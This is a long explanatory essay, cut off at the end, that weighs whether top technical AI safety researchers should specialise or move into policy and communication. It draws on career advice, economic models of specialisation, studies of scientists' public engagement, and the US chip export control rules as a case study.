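# Should highly technical AI researchers specialise, or also do policy work and public communication?

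## What exactly is being decided?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways its developers did not intend. One part of it is technical safety research, which means making AI systems behave as intended and measuring what they can do. Its branches include alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside a system) and evaluations (testing a system for dangerous abilities). Policy work means designing, assessing, advocating or carrying out rules for AI, inside or outside government. Public communication means explaining AI and its risks to people outside the field, through articles, interviews, talks, open letters or books.

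The strongest technical researchers could in principle do research, policy work or public communication, and people in the field disagree about what they should do. Some want them to keep deepening skills that few others have. Others point out that governments are short of people who understand the technology, and want at least some of the best researchers to spend time on policy or public communication.

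### What each kind of work involves

A technical safety researcher spends the week on experiments or proofs. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, describes empirical researchers as working directly with AI models. They think of a way a model might go wrong, build and run a test for it, and try out remedies. Much of this is programming. Theoretical researchers spend more of their time proving theorems and building mathematical frameworks, often about systems that do not exist yet. A research lead proposes projects and manages the team of contributors who carry them out. They produce papers, code, tests and training methods that AI companies can adopt. On the skill required, Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.

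A policy adviser works for decision-makers, most of whom have no time to study AI. Members of the US Congress rely on staff they trust (80,000 Hours, *AI policy in the US government*, 2026), so even fairly junior staff can affect what happens. The adviser reads proposals, writes briefing notes for a lawmaker or agency head, drafts bill text or agency rules, and keeps up with people in other offices, because officials often settle things in informal conversation. Staff in a lawmaker's own office handle AI alongside several other subjects, while committee staff write more of the bills. Advisers at think tanks, which are research organisations outside government, publish reports and brief officials.

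An advocate's main job is to persuade lawmakers or the public to support a policy. Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes this work in unusual detail, as done in Britain for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of British legislatures, perhaps three a week. García Martínez spent much of the remaining time getting meetings and preparing for them, which meant writing to politicians without an introduction, following up until they answered, and checking the parliamentary record for what each had said about AI. A briefing took about 45 minutes and included a clear request to support ControlAI's campaign in public. One in three of the lawmakers agreed, though they had all already accepted a meeting. ControlAI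 also measures its output by briefings and supporters. In little more than a year it briefed over 200 parliamentarians and assembled a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to national security.

Communicators' weeks vary the most. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, mentioned press work for organisations and independent writing when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed him in May 2026. A journalist reads papers, questions researchers and explains their answers in a piece that a reader can follow in ten minutes. Others give talks, take calls from reporters or demonstrate AI models to an audience. Many people do both advocacy and communication, but an advocate wants a decision at the end of a meeting, whereas a communicator may only want people to understand the subject better.

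These jobs build on one another. To show lawmakers in Parliament how people might lose control of AI, the advocate García Martínez used an experimental study from the safety group Apollo Research and an article in *The Times* that made the study readable. The researchers, the journalist and the advocate did not need to do one another's work, but someone had to know that the study existed and what it did and did not prove.

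### Three questions

Arguments about specialising often treat three questions as one: how a researcher should divide their working week, which career they should choose, and how the field should distribute its people among research, policy and communication.

A field can need more policy advisers even if a particular researcher should stay in research, and that researcher may still be the best person for a short policy task. Suppose a field has 100 technical researchers and five policy advisers who understand AI, and would do better with fifteen advisers. Then ten researchers should move, but that doesn't settle which ten. One of the hundred is better than anyone else at detecting deception in AI models and finds committee work exhausting. Several of the others enjoy politics, and the field would lose less research if they moved, so this researcher should stay in research. Now suppose a parliamentary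 committee is drafting a rule on deception tests, and its clerk asks for three hours of somebody's time to find out whether such tests work. Nobody else can answer as well, and three hours away would barely reduce this researcher's output, so they should meet the committee.

Different people also make each decision. Researchers and their managers decide how researchers spend their week. Researchers choose their own careers, within the limits of what employers offer. No one person decides how the field divides its people between technical work, policy and communication, but funders, training programmes and career advisers all influence it.

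Researchers can also do one kind of work first and another later, so part of the decision is which to do first. 80,000 Hours notes that people who start in technical research may be able to move into governance later, because governance work often benefits from technical training, which most people lack. Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, gave similar advice about journalism on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that a person can specialise in an important topic first and switch to writing about it if a good opening appears. Neither source's advice shows that returning to research is as easy.

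### Four options

For a highly technical researcher, the realistic choices come down to four.

| Option | Where the working week goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time specialist | Nearly all of it on technical research | An interpretability researcher who publishes papers and declines interviews |
| Specialist with a small share of outside work | Mostly research, with up to about a day a week on policy or communication | The same researcher, who comments on draft standards and sometimes talks to reporters |
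| Bridge role | Mainly on connecting technical knowledge with policy decisions | A researcher at a think tank who works out how a regulator could check a company's safety claims |
| Complete move | Policy or communication, with little or no research | A former researcher who joins a senator's staff or becomes a journalist |

The limit of one day a week on outside work is a convention, and a researcher may go over it in a busy month. A specialist who does a little outside work has the same career as a full-time specialist but divides the week differently. Taking a bridge role or moving completely into policy or communication means changing jobs.

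The hardest distinction is between research and the bridge role, because technical governance has elements of both. It is technical work that makes AI rules workable, such as defining thresholds, designing tests and verifying that companies comply. The essay *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* treats it as separate from both alignment research and non-technical policy, but in practice the categories overlap. One 80,000 Hours career review gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of empirical safety research, while another, *Technical governance* (2026), describes it as a leading auditor. An evaluator there might run the same experiment under either heading, so the distinction depends on the main task of the job. Someone who designs tests chiefly to learn about models is a specialist, while designing them chiefly so that regulators can rely on them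 is a bridge role.

### How career advice changed, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, when AI policy was barely a profession, Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* with 80,000 Hours. He considered policy as important as technical safety research and more neglected. He estimated that less than a tenth of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later, and his list of nearly all the research groups doing serious work on them had eight entries. The guide divided the field into research, jobs in government and industry, advocacy, and recruitment. Brundage put analysis ahead of advocacy because there were few good proposals to advocate. Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, asked him about progress, and Brundage answered that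 people had a better idea of what they wanted to avoid but nothing yet that anyone could readily act on.

Brundage was already encouraging technical people to switch. He called the path from AI research to policy "particularly exciting", partly because so few people with strong technical backgrounds had taken it. He also warned that they would need policy expertise, and suggested that they work with someone who had it and learn while contributing.

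After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, interest in regulating AI grew through 2023, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, and discussion of catastrophic risk became more prominent. People in the field began to approach governments directly. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, one of them recalls starting on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety in March 2023, helping to answer a US government request for comments on AI accountability, and then talking to congressional offices.

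By March 2024 the advice was aimed at technical readers. In *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, 80,000 Hours admitted that its long-standing enthusiasm for safety research had given some of them the impression that research was their main option, and said this was not necessarily true. Experts in Washington had reported that employers there sought out people with even a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning.

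In late August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* moved AI governance and policy to first place among its recommended career paths and technical safety research to second. One reason was that governance jobs were multiplying and the field was less developed than safety research. This helps in deciding where the next hundred people should go, but is little guide to what a particular top researcher should do. Another was that many people with technical track records had already chosen governance, which is weak evidence that they were right to. A stronger reason was that even if researchers find a way to make AI much safer, rules will probably be needed to ensure that companies apply it consistently. 80,000 Hours added that safety research remained "extremely valuable" and would be the best option for many people who suited it.

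By April 2026 the advice had widened again. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* addresses people without technical skills, but it also mentions former technical staff who now work in communications, policy or operations because they think the need there is greater. It does not compare them with people who stayed in technical work. In the May 2026 interview, Todd told Qureshi that more technical researchers "would still be great", and that organisations also reported shortages in operations, communications and policy.

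All of this advice is judgement based largely on conversations with people in the field, and much of it comes from one organisation, 80,000 Hours. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds work on AI risk, so the advice comes from inside the community it describes. The advice is better evidence of what that community believed in a given year than of what a particular researcher would achieve by moving.

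### The case on each side

The argument for specialising is that very few people can do the hardest technical work, while many can lobby, draft or write, so an hour spent on politics displaces more valuable work for a top researcher than for anyone else. Jacob Steinhardt, who works at the AI research organisation Transluce, warns in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that technical people who enter politics give up their "main comparative advantage" to compete with experienced operators in a crowded field. He thinks safety work inside companies does little to change the commercial pressures on those companies, and he would have technical people contribute to governance by building the measuring tools that regulation needs.

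On the other side, people argue that rules written without technical knowledge tend to fail, that governments have too few people with that knowledge, and that good safety research may protect nobody if companies can ignore it. Brundage and 80,000 Hours have both urged technical people to go into policy for similar reasons. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, a position paper by Reuel, Soder, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), calls for machine learning researchers to do the technical work that regulation depends on and for governing institutions to acquire more technical expertise.

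Some of the conflict is only apparent. Steinhardt calls politics crowded, while 80,000 Hours reports far more openings in technical governance than people qualified to fill them. Both can be right, because the crowd is political professionals and the openings are for people who can read a machine learning paper. Sources also differ on how much political talent the work takes. The essay *Techies Wanted* says that most such roles need neither a long political background nor unusual social skills, while 80,000 Hours rates relationships as highly as expertise for jobs in the US government. The essay covers technical research for policy as well as government posts, which probably explains much of the difference.

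A harder disagreement is over who should fill the openings. If a bachelor's degree in computer science is enough for many posts in Washington, the shortage is a good reason for competent technical people to go there, but a much weaker reason to send the few who can lead research.

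## Why might the best technical researchers do most good by specialising?

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the division of labour, in which people split work into separate jobs and each person mostly does one. Smith thought it had raised workers' output more than anything else. *Specialization under Uncertainty* (Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh, 2004) summarises Smith's reasons. People become more skilful at a task they repeat, they save time by not switching between tasks, and a time-saving machine is easier to invent for a narrow task.

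All of this applies to technical safety research. Someone who has run hundreds of interpretability experiments can often see at once why a new one failed. A researcher who spends a day at a ministry may need part of the next to get back into a half-finished proof. A team that runs the same kind of test every week has good reason to write software for it.

The time it takes to learn a skill is another reason to specialise. According to Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh's summary, Rosen's *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983) emphasised that acquiring a skill is a fixed cost. A skill takes the same time to learn however much a person uses it afterwards, so the return on learning it rises with use. Suppose interpretability and legislative work each take two years to learn, and a career lasts twelve years. A specialist gets ten years of skilled work, while someone who learns both gets eight.

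This reason would hold even if everyone had the same natural talent. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, assume this in their model because they think people acquire most of their advantages over one another by specialising. In their example, a surgeon operates better than a doctor who performs surgery only occasionally, partly from practice and partly because the surgeon has more reason to study surgery. If they are right, much of what makes a top safety researcher hard to replace comes from past practice and study. The case for staying in research is then stronger for someone with ten years' experience than for a gifted student, who would give up much less by choosing policy.

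### A growing amount to learn

As knowledge in a field accumulates, newcomers need longer to reach its frontier. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2008) argues that they can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower area. Jones looked for signs of both in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and birth dates for about 55,000 inventors showed that the average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Among inventors who worked alone, specialisation rose by about 6% a decade, measured by how rarely they changed technical field between one patent and the next.

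Inventors also specialised more and worked in larger teams in deeper fields, where each patent built on more earlier patents. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 technical categories. Jones counted only first patents between the ages of 25 and 35, which limits how far those averages could differ. Still, the pattern suggests that people in deeper fields train for about as long as everyone else and learn a narrower range of material.

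People who specialise can do less alone, because they know less of their field. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did. The burden of knowledge is therefore a reason to specialise as part of a team, since a specialist without colleagues who have the missing skills may produce nothing that works.

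It is less clear how heavy this burden is in AI safety, which is a young field. The forum essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* argues against Jones that new discoveries often replace old knowledge completely, so the next generation has less to learn. Deep learning did something like this in language processing, where researchers once needed to know a lot of linguistics. In AI safety, the speed of change probably matters more than the size of the literature. A researcher who leaves for two years will return to different models and methods, and will have to repeat some of the initial learning that Rosen treats as a fixed cost.

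### Who should do the policy work?

Smith and Rosen explain why people should specialise, but not who should do which job. David Ricardo answered that question for countries in 1817. In his example, Portugal can make both wine and cloth with less labour than England. Both countries still gain if Portugal makes wine and England makes cloth, because Portugal gives up more wine for each piece of cloth than England does.

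Economists call this comparative advantage. It depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up to do something. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if their opportunity cost is lower than someone else's, even if they do the task worse. This is the idea behind Steinhardt's warning to technical people about going into politics.

Suppose A is a top safety researcher who would also be good at policy, and B is a competent policy adviser who can do a little research.

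| | Research units in a full year | Policy units in a full year | Research given up per policy unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

A is better at both jobs. But A gives up 1.67 units of research for each unit of policy work, while B gives up only a quarter of a unit, so B should do the policy work. If each does one job, together they produce 10 units of research and 4 of policy. If both divide their year equally between the jobs, they produce 5.5 and 5. They could produce the same 5 units of policy and 8.33 units of research if B did policy all year and A helped for two months.

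The example shows who should move into policy first, but how many people should move depends on how much policy is worth. If a unit of policy is worth less than a quarter of a unit of research, A and B should both do research. If it is worth more than 1.67 units of research, both should do policy, even though A is brilliant at research. So someone could accept every number in the table and still want top researchers in government, if they value policy highly enough.

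They could also object that a unit of policy work from A is not equivalent to one from B. Comparative advantage applies only where B can do the job at all, and some questions, such as whether a test for deception in AI models can be trusted, may be beyond B however long B works on them.

### When A's advice makes B more productive

So far A and B have worked separately, but research and policy work can be complementary, meaning that each makes the other more productive. Suppose B wastes much of the year on proposals that are technically unworkable, and A could prevent this with 5% of a working year, or about two and a half weeks. If that doubles B's output, the pair's total goes from 10 units of research and 4 of policy to 9.5 of research and 8 of policy. If A had spent the same 5% doing policy work alone, that would have added only 0.3 units of policy.

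Doubling B's output is a generous assumption, but the conclusion holds for much smaller effects, because A's advice has to raise B's output by only 7.5% to match what A could do alone in the same time. The conclusion doesn't hold if B already understands the subject well, or if B's superiors ignore technical points whoever makes them. A second 5% of A's year would almost certainly help less than the first, since A would already have dealt with the worst mistakes.

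A specialist's best outside work is therefore often advising someone who does policy full time, and A can do a lot of that while remaining a specialist.

### How much time should one researcher spend outside research?

The example with A and B assumes that a researcher who works 5% less on research produces 5% less. Smith's and Rosen's reasons suggest that the loss is larger, because a part-time researcher still has to keep up with the field and loses time in switching. A second invented model allows for this. If x is the share of working time that a researcher spends outside research, the total value of the year is

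value = 100(1 − x)^1.5 + k√x

The first part is the value of research, which is 100 for somebody who does nothing else. Because of the power of 1.5, a researcher who spends half their time on research produces only about 35% as much, and moving the first 5% of their time away from research reduces output by 7.4%. The second part is the value of outside work, and k is the value of a full year of it. Because of the square root, the first hours of outside work count most, as they would if people brought a researcher their most important questions first.

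| Share of time outside research | Value if k = 40 | Value if k = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 101.5 | 119.4 |
| 20% | 89.4 | 125.2 |
| All | 40 | 120 |

When k is 40, the best share of time to spend outside research is just under 2%, or about a week a year, and a day a week is too much. When k is 120, a full year of outside work is worth more than a full year of research, but the researcher still does best by staying in research four days a week. When k reaches about 130, leaving research completely becomes better than any mixture. The best mixture at that point has about a quarter of the year outside research, so the best share jumps from about a quarter to the whole year. No share in between is best for any value of k in this model, which makes a half-and-half career look like a poor choice.

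All this depends on the shape of the two curves. *Personal Increasing Returns*, a paper on how people invest in skills, argues that even the direction of a policy's effect can depend on whether a person's returns increase with specialisation. If a researcher does all their best thinking in four hours a day and fits calls to officials into the other four, the power should be below 1. With a power of 0.8, giving up 5% of research time would reduce research output by only 4%.

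The square-root assumption is also doubtful. Much policy work achieves little at first, since it takes time to learn how a legislature operates and get to know its staff. If the first 5% of the year spent on this work produces nothing, and the square root applies only to the time after it, the researcher should do no outside work when k is 40, but the best share rises to about 27% when k is 120. A short call from an official who already knows what to ask doesn't require this preparation, so the square root suits advice much better than lobbying.

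The formula also adds the two parts together, which assumes that neither affects the other. But a researcher may be useful to officials only because of their current research, in which case the figures for a complete move to policy are too high. On the other hand, the model covers only a single year, so it leaves out how someone who moves completely will get better at policy over time.

### Why everyone should not make the same choice

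Even if research is the best choice for each strong researcher separately, it can be a mistake for all of them to choose it. Kitcher (1990) illustrates why in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, with chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They have two methods, and everyone agrees that the first is more likely to work. Each chemist sensibly chooses the first method, so if it fails, nobody finds the structure.

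Kitcher works out how the chemists should have divided themselves. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited effort, N the number of chemists, and r a measure of how quickly both methods respond to extra people. If each extra person adds less than the last, and the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number of people for the first method is

n = (rN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2r

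Suppose 100 chemists can choose between two methods, the first with a 50% chance of working and the second with a 30% chance, and r is 0.05, so 20 people are enough to realise about 63% of a method's potential. If all 100 use the first method, they have a 50% chance of success. If 55 use the first and 45 use the second, the chance rises to 74%. The hundredth person on the first method adds almost nothing, because the other 99 have already done nearly all that it allows.

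Policy and research depend on each other, whereas either of the methods available to Kitcher's chemists would have been enough on its own. Safety techniques need rules to make companies use them, and a rule that requires safe models achieves little if nobody knows how to build them. It is therefore more important for a field to cover both. Career advice that ranks the options in the same order for everybody can work against this.

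Still, each of Kitcher's chemists uses one method full time. The variety is across the community, so it gives no individual a reason to divide their week. Kitcher's model also leaves out differences in talent, so it shows that some people should take the less popular path but not which people. Comparative advantage suggests that people like B should be the first to take it.

Kitcher considers a second case, in which a method makes slow progress until enough people work on it. One person who switches to it alone achieves very little, so several have to switch together. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this, because their students move with them. If policy work is like this, a single researcher who joins a ministry may be discouraged, even though a team of five would have been well worth sending. Too few researchers would then move into policy if each decided alone.

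### What specialists cost one another

The more finely people divide their work, the more effort they spend coordinating it. Becker and Murphy treat this as the main limit on specialisation. In their model, each person's net output is the benefit of specialising minus the losses from coordination, and both rise with the number of specialists in a team. A team is the best size when one more specialist would add as much loss as benefit. Losses arise when, for example, people misunderstand each other, do less than their share, or hold out for better terms because the others cannot finish without them.

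They point out that most paediatricians do not specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Similarly, historians could each study only a few years, but they would then have to check everything with the colleagues who covered the years on either side.

The closest parallel to AI policy is law and economics. Lawyers and economists can work together, but some people avoid the effort of coordinating by taking advanced degrees in both subjects. Becker and Murphy add that joint degrees are rarer in health economics, because a medical degree takes much more investment than a law degree. So it makes sense for one person to have both skills when the second takes little investment to learn and specialists in the two fields would find it hard to explain things to each other.

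Both conditions vary a great deal in AI. An adviser who wants a law against deceptive models has to turn "deceptive" into something a company can test for, and may go back and forth with a researcher many times before the wording is right. One person who understood both sides would save that effort. But it is usually easier for the adviser to learn some machine learning than for the researcher to learn government. Employers in Washington accept modest degrees, which suggests that the technical half of many jobs doesn't take a great researcher's knowledge. When the question is at the edge of what anyone knows, it is usually easier for the researcher to learn government, because the technical half takes years to acquire and the researcher already has it.

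Uncertainty about which skills will be in demand is another reason to learn two. Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh model workers who must choose their skills before they know which of two industries will do well. Some workers always specialise fully, but if the swings between the industries are large enough, others learn both skills so that they can work wherever the pay is better. The more workers dislike risk, the smaller the swings need to be for this to happen. They also find that workers left to themselves generally specialise too little, because each is protecting their own income. A planner who could compensate workers whose industry did badly would have more of them specialise.

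A safety researcher faces a similar choice, since nobody knows whether research or regulation will matter more in five years. But people who care about the total result have less reason to prepare for both possibilities themselves, because the field can have specialists of both kinds. A second skill is still useful to someone who might have to switch quickly, provided it takes little effort to keep up.

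Finally, the comparative advantage argument assumes that someone like B, who gives up less research for each unit of policy work, is available. If a vacancy would otherwise stay empty or a committee has nobody else to ask, A has to compare 0.3 units of policy work with the half unit of research that the same 5% of a year would have produced. The first units of policy work in an empty office may be worth far more than later ones, so A could easily be right to do them.

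Even then, A might do better to train someone like B. Suppose the training would take a tenth of A's year and the new person would stay for three years. A would give up one unit of research and gain 12 units of policy work, or about 0.08 units of research for each unit of policy work. The case for leaving policy to others therefore depends on how scarce people like B are and how quickly the field can train them.

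### Do researchers who engage with the public produce less?

Both models assume that outside work takes something away from research. Many scientists think so too, and some think worse of colleagues who do it. The Sagan effect, named after the astronomer and broadcaster Carl Sagan, is the belief that the more popular scientists are with the public, the less real science they do. But according to *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage*, Sagan himself published an average of one peer-reviewed paper a month throughout a career of nearly forty years, and Harvard still refused him tenure.

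In *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008) tested the belief on a much larger group. Scientists at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, have to list their public talks, interviews, school visits and similar activities in annual reports. Jensen and colleagues matched the reports for 2004 to 2006 with publication records and obtained reliable data on 3,659 scientists, mostly in the natural sciences and engineering.

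The scientists in the study who had done some public communication published more, averaging 2.38 papers a year against a comparison figure of 2.28. The study also measured each scientist's h-index divided by the length of their career. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. In the life sciences, the result averaged 0.81 for those who communicated with the public and 0.75 for those who did not. In the physical sciences, the averages were 0.73 and 0.68. The differences in chemistry and engineering were too small to distinguish from chance.

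This is good evidence against the idea that only weak scientists talk to the public, but poor evidence that talking to the public doesn't reduce a scientist's research. Suppose one scientist would publish 3 papers a year if left alone, but publishes 2.8 because she spends time talking to journalists, while a colleague who never talks to journalists publishes 2.3. The data would show a positive link between outside work and publishing, even though outside work reduced the first scientist's research.

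The study contains signs of this kind of selection. Senior scientists did more public communication than junior ones and had better publication records. Among scientists of the same rank, age, sex and discipline, the link between the h-index and public communication as a whole disappeared. It remained for work with the press, where journalists choose whom to call. Scientists who took part in open days, which they can join without an invitation, had slightly lower h-indexes than comparable scientists who did not.

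Jensen and colleagues discuss several explanations and think more than one applies. Journalists and institutions seek out the most successful scientists. Some people have the energy or ability to do more of everything. Senior scientists spend more of their time on general questions, which suit a wider audience, and they have junior staff who keep the laboratory going while they are away. Public work may also improve research by bringing new contacts and ideas, though Jensen and colleagues do not claim that this effect is the main one. Only this last explanation implies that a researcher would publish more by doing more outside work.

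Bentley and Kyvik (2011), a later study, compared academics in 13 countries. *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage* reports that, like the French study, it found a positive relationship between research productivity and public engagement. This makes it less likely that the French result was peculiar to France. Selection could still explain both results, because journalists in the other countries presumably also prefer successful scientists. A better test would follow researchers before and after an outside event that brought them public work they had not sought, and compare them with similar colleagues who had no such event.

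Most of the active scientists also did little outside work. Jensen and colleagues counted anyone with at least one public activity in three years as active, and only 4% of scientists across the whole CNRS had done ten or more. A safety researcher who spends a day a week on policy would do more in a few months than most of the active French scientists did in the whole period.

Teaching is the one activity the study measured in hours, and CNRS researchers are not required to teach. Those who taught for about 20 to 30 hours a year had the best citation scores, and scores fell among those who taught more. Selection may also explain this pattern. Taken at face value, it is consistent with a few days of outside work a year doing no harm to research, but it doesn't suggest that a day a week would be equally harmless.

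## What does a person who bridges technical and policy work contribute?

Someone who bridges technical and policy work knows what to ask researchers and how to turn their answers into rules. If nobody in a government can do this, it will gain little from two weeks of a top researcher's advice. People in this role may also do technical governance directly, for example by designing tests. 80,000 Hours divides the work into three stages: coming up with policy ideas that fit how AI systems work, assessing whether they are feasible, and implementing them.

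A drafter who doesn't know the technology can easily define a proposal's scope too narrowly or too broadly. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe both mistakes in the debate over autonomous weapons. One influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention, which leaves out most weapons now in use. Critics object that another definition, which the United States submitted to the United Nations, could include naval mines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a definition based on behaviour, with extra oversight for any weapon that depends on machine learning to function and uses it in decisions about lethal force. An official could apply that definition to a real drone, although governments that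 fear losing a military advantage may still reject it.

Judging feasibility mostly means asking how anyone could tell whether a company had complied. Suppose a bill requires companies to remove a model's knowledge of how to make dangerous pathogens. Before voting, legislators need to know whether a test can distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has only learned to refuse, and whether a user could restore the knowledge with a little extra training.

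Carrying out a rule includes writing the tests, inspecting companies and answering their questions. It also includes revising the rule when it fails, as the United States did with its controls on AI chips.

### How Nvidia designed a chip to fit the rule

In October 2022 the US government set out to stop China from buying the chips that companies use to train advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had to describe those chips in numbers an exporter could check. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that met two conditions.

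For one condition, the exporter multiplied the number of operations a chip could do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, which a chip doing 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second reached exactly. The other condition set a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. This speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

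Nvidia's A100, a chip for data centres, met both conditions. By early November Chinese sellers were advertising a replacement, the A800. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the A100's 600. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. The company later made a similar change to its much faster H100 and sold it as the H800. The scores below follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

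| | A100 | A800 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation score (limit 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 15,800 |
| Data exchange in gigabytes per second (2022 limit 600) | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? | Yes | No | No |
| Calculation score per square millimetre (2023 limit 5.92) | 6.0 | 6.0 | about 19 |
| Licence needed for China under the 2023 rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

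People disagreed about how much the slower links mattered. Wayne Lam, an analyst whom Lee interviewed, called them a clear downgrade for a data centre with thousands of chips. *Wafer Wars*, from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, put performance in real AI work at nearly the same level as before. The slowdown depends on how long chips spend waiting for data. At 400 gigabytes a second, the same data takes one and a half times as long to arrive. If an A100 spends 10% of its time waiting, training on A800s takes 5% longer, and if it spends 40%, 20% longer. Engineers can reduce the loss by having chips calculate while they wait. By October 2023 the bureau had concluded that some chips outside the rule were "nearly comparable" for training, and according to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China.

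The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange condition, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. It also added a limit on performance density, the calculation score divided by the chip's area, which the Bureau described as a way to "preempt future workarounds". Suppose Nvidia had divided the A100's design into three smaller chips, each with a score of 1,664. Each would have been well under 4,800, and a Chinese company could have bought three times as many. The new rule would still have covered these chips, because they would have been as dense as the A100 and it applied to data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

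A simpler revision would have lowered the limit to 1,600 for every chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this would also have covered old data-centre chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. For chips slightly below the new limits, exporters had to notify the bureau 25 days before shipping to China. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, a summary by the think tank CSIS, calls this a "gray zone" for chips that meet the limits but defeat the purpose of the rule.

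Nvidia designed another chip for China anyway, the H20. Its score was 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the duty to notify began for a chip of its density. It also had a lot of fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. The government kept revising the controls. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and in July it said it would grant them.

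### What could an expert have caught?

The biggest flaw in the 2022 rule was that it required a licence only for chips that met thresholds for both calculating power and link speed. A chip of unlimited calculating power therefore needed no licence if its links were slow enough. A hardware specialist would probably have noticed this in an afternoon, and would have known that slowing a link is much easier than designing a new chip.

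Expert readers found other problems after publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 public comments on 78 topics. Several came from exporters who could not work out a chip's score, because the rule relied on counting "operations", which the industry did not define consistently. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it with help from a technical advisory committee. In the revision, the bureau mistakenly told one commenter that it was keeping the data-exchange condition, which the new text had removed.

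The bureau consulted its advisory committees for technical advice before publishing the 2022 rule. It says it then had to act fast because a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Industry also conveys its views through the committees, and the people who know most about a chip often work for the company that sells it. Outsiders cannot tell whether an adviser warned about the word "and" and was overruled by officials. The case therefore supports having independent specialists on staff before an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that one more brilliant adviser would have changed the outcome.

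Even a perfect specification would have left other ways around the rule. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes smaller Chinese businesses smuggling restricted chips, and estimates that 40,000 to 50,000 of those chips were already in China. If this estimate and the one from SemiAnalysis are roughly right, far more chips reached China legally through the flaw in the specification. Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, which the 2023 revision tried to prevent, or rent time on chips in someone else's data centre.

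The rental problem is the best example of the limits of expertise. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed it out. The bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern, and CSET expected new restrictions within about a year. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the gap. People in government had understood the problem for more than two years by then, so better technical advice would not have saved much of that time.

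An engineer also could not settle how much trade the United States should give up. Nvidia had estimated that the first restrictions might affect $400 million of sales in one quarter. Engineers can't remove the conflict between clear rules and flexible ones either. If a limit is precise, exporters know what they may sell, but Nvidia also knows exactly what to design to stay within it. Officials can use a vaguer limit to stop a chip that defeats the purpose of the rule, though cautious companies may also stop selling harmless products.

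### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Regulators cannot measure how dangerous an AI model is before it exists, so several governments have used the amount of computation used to train it as a stand-in for danger. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law it passed later that year. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

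The great advantage of this measure is that a company can calculate it in advance. A common approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

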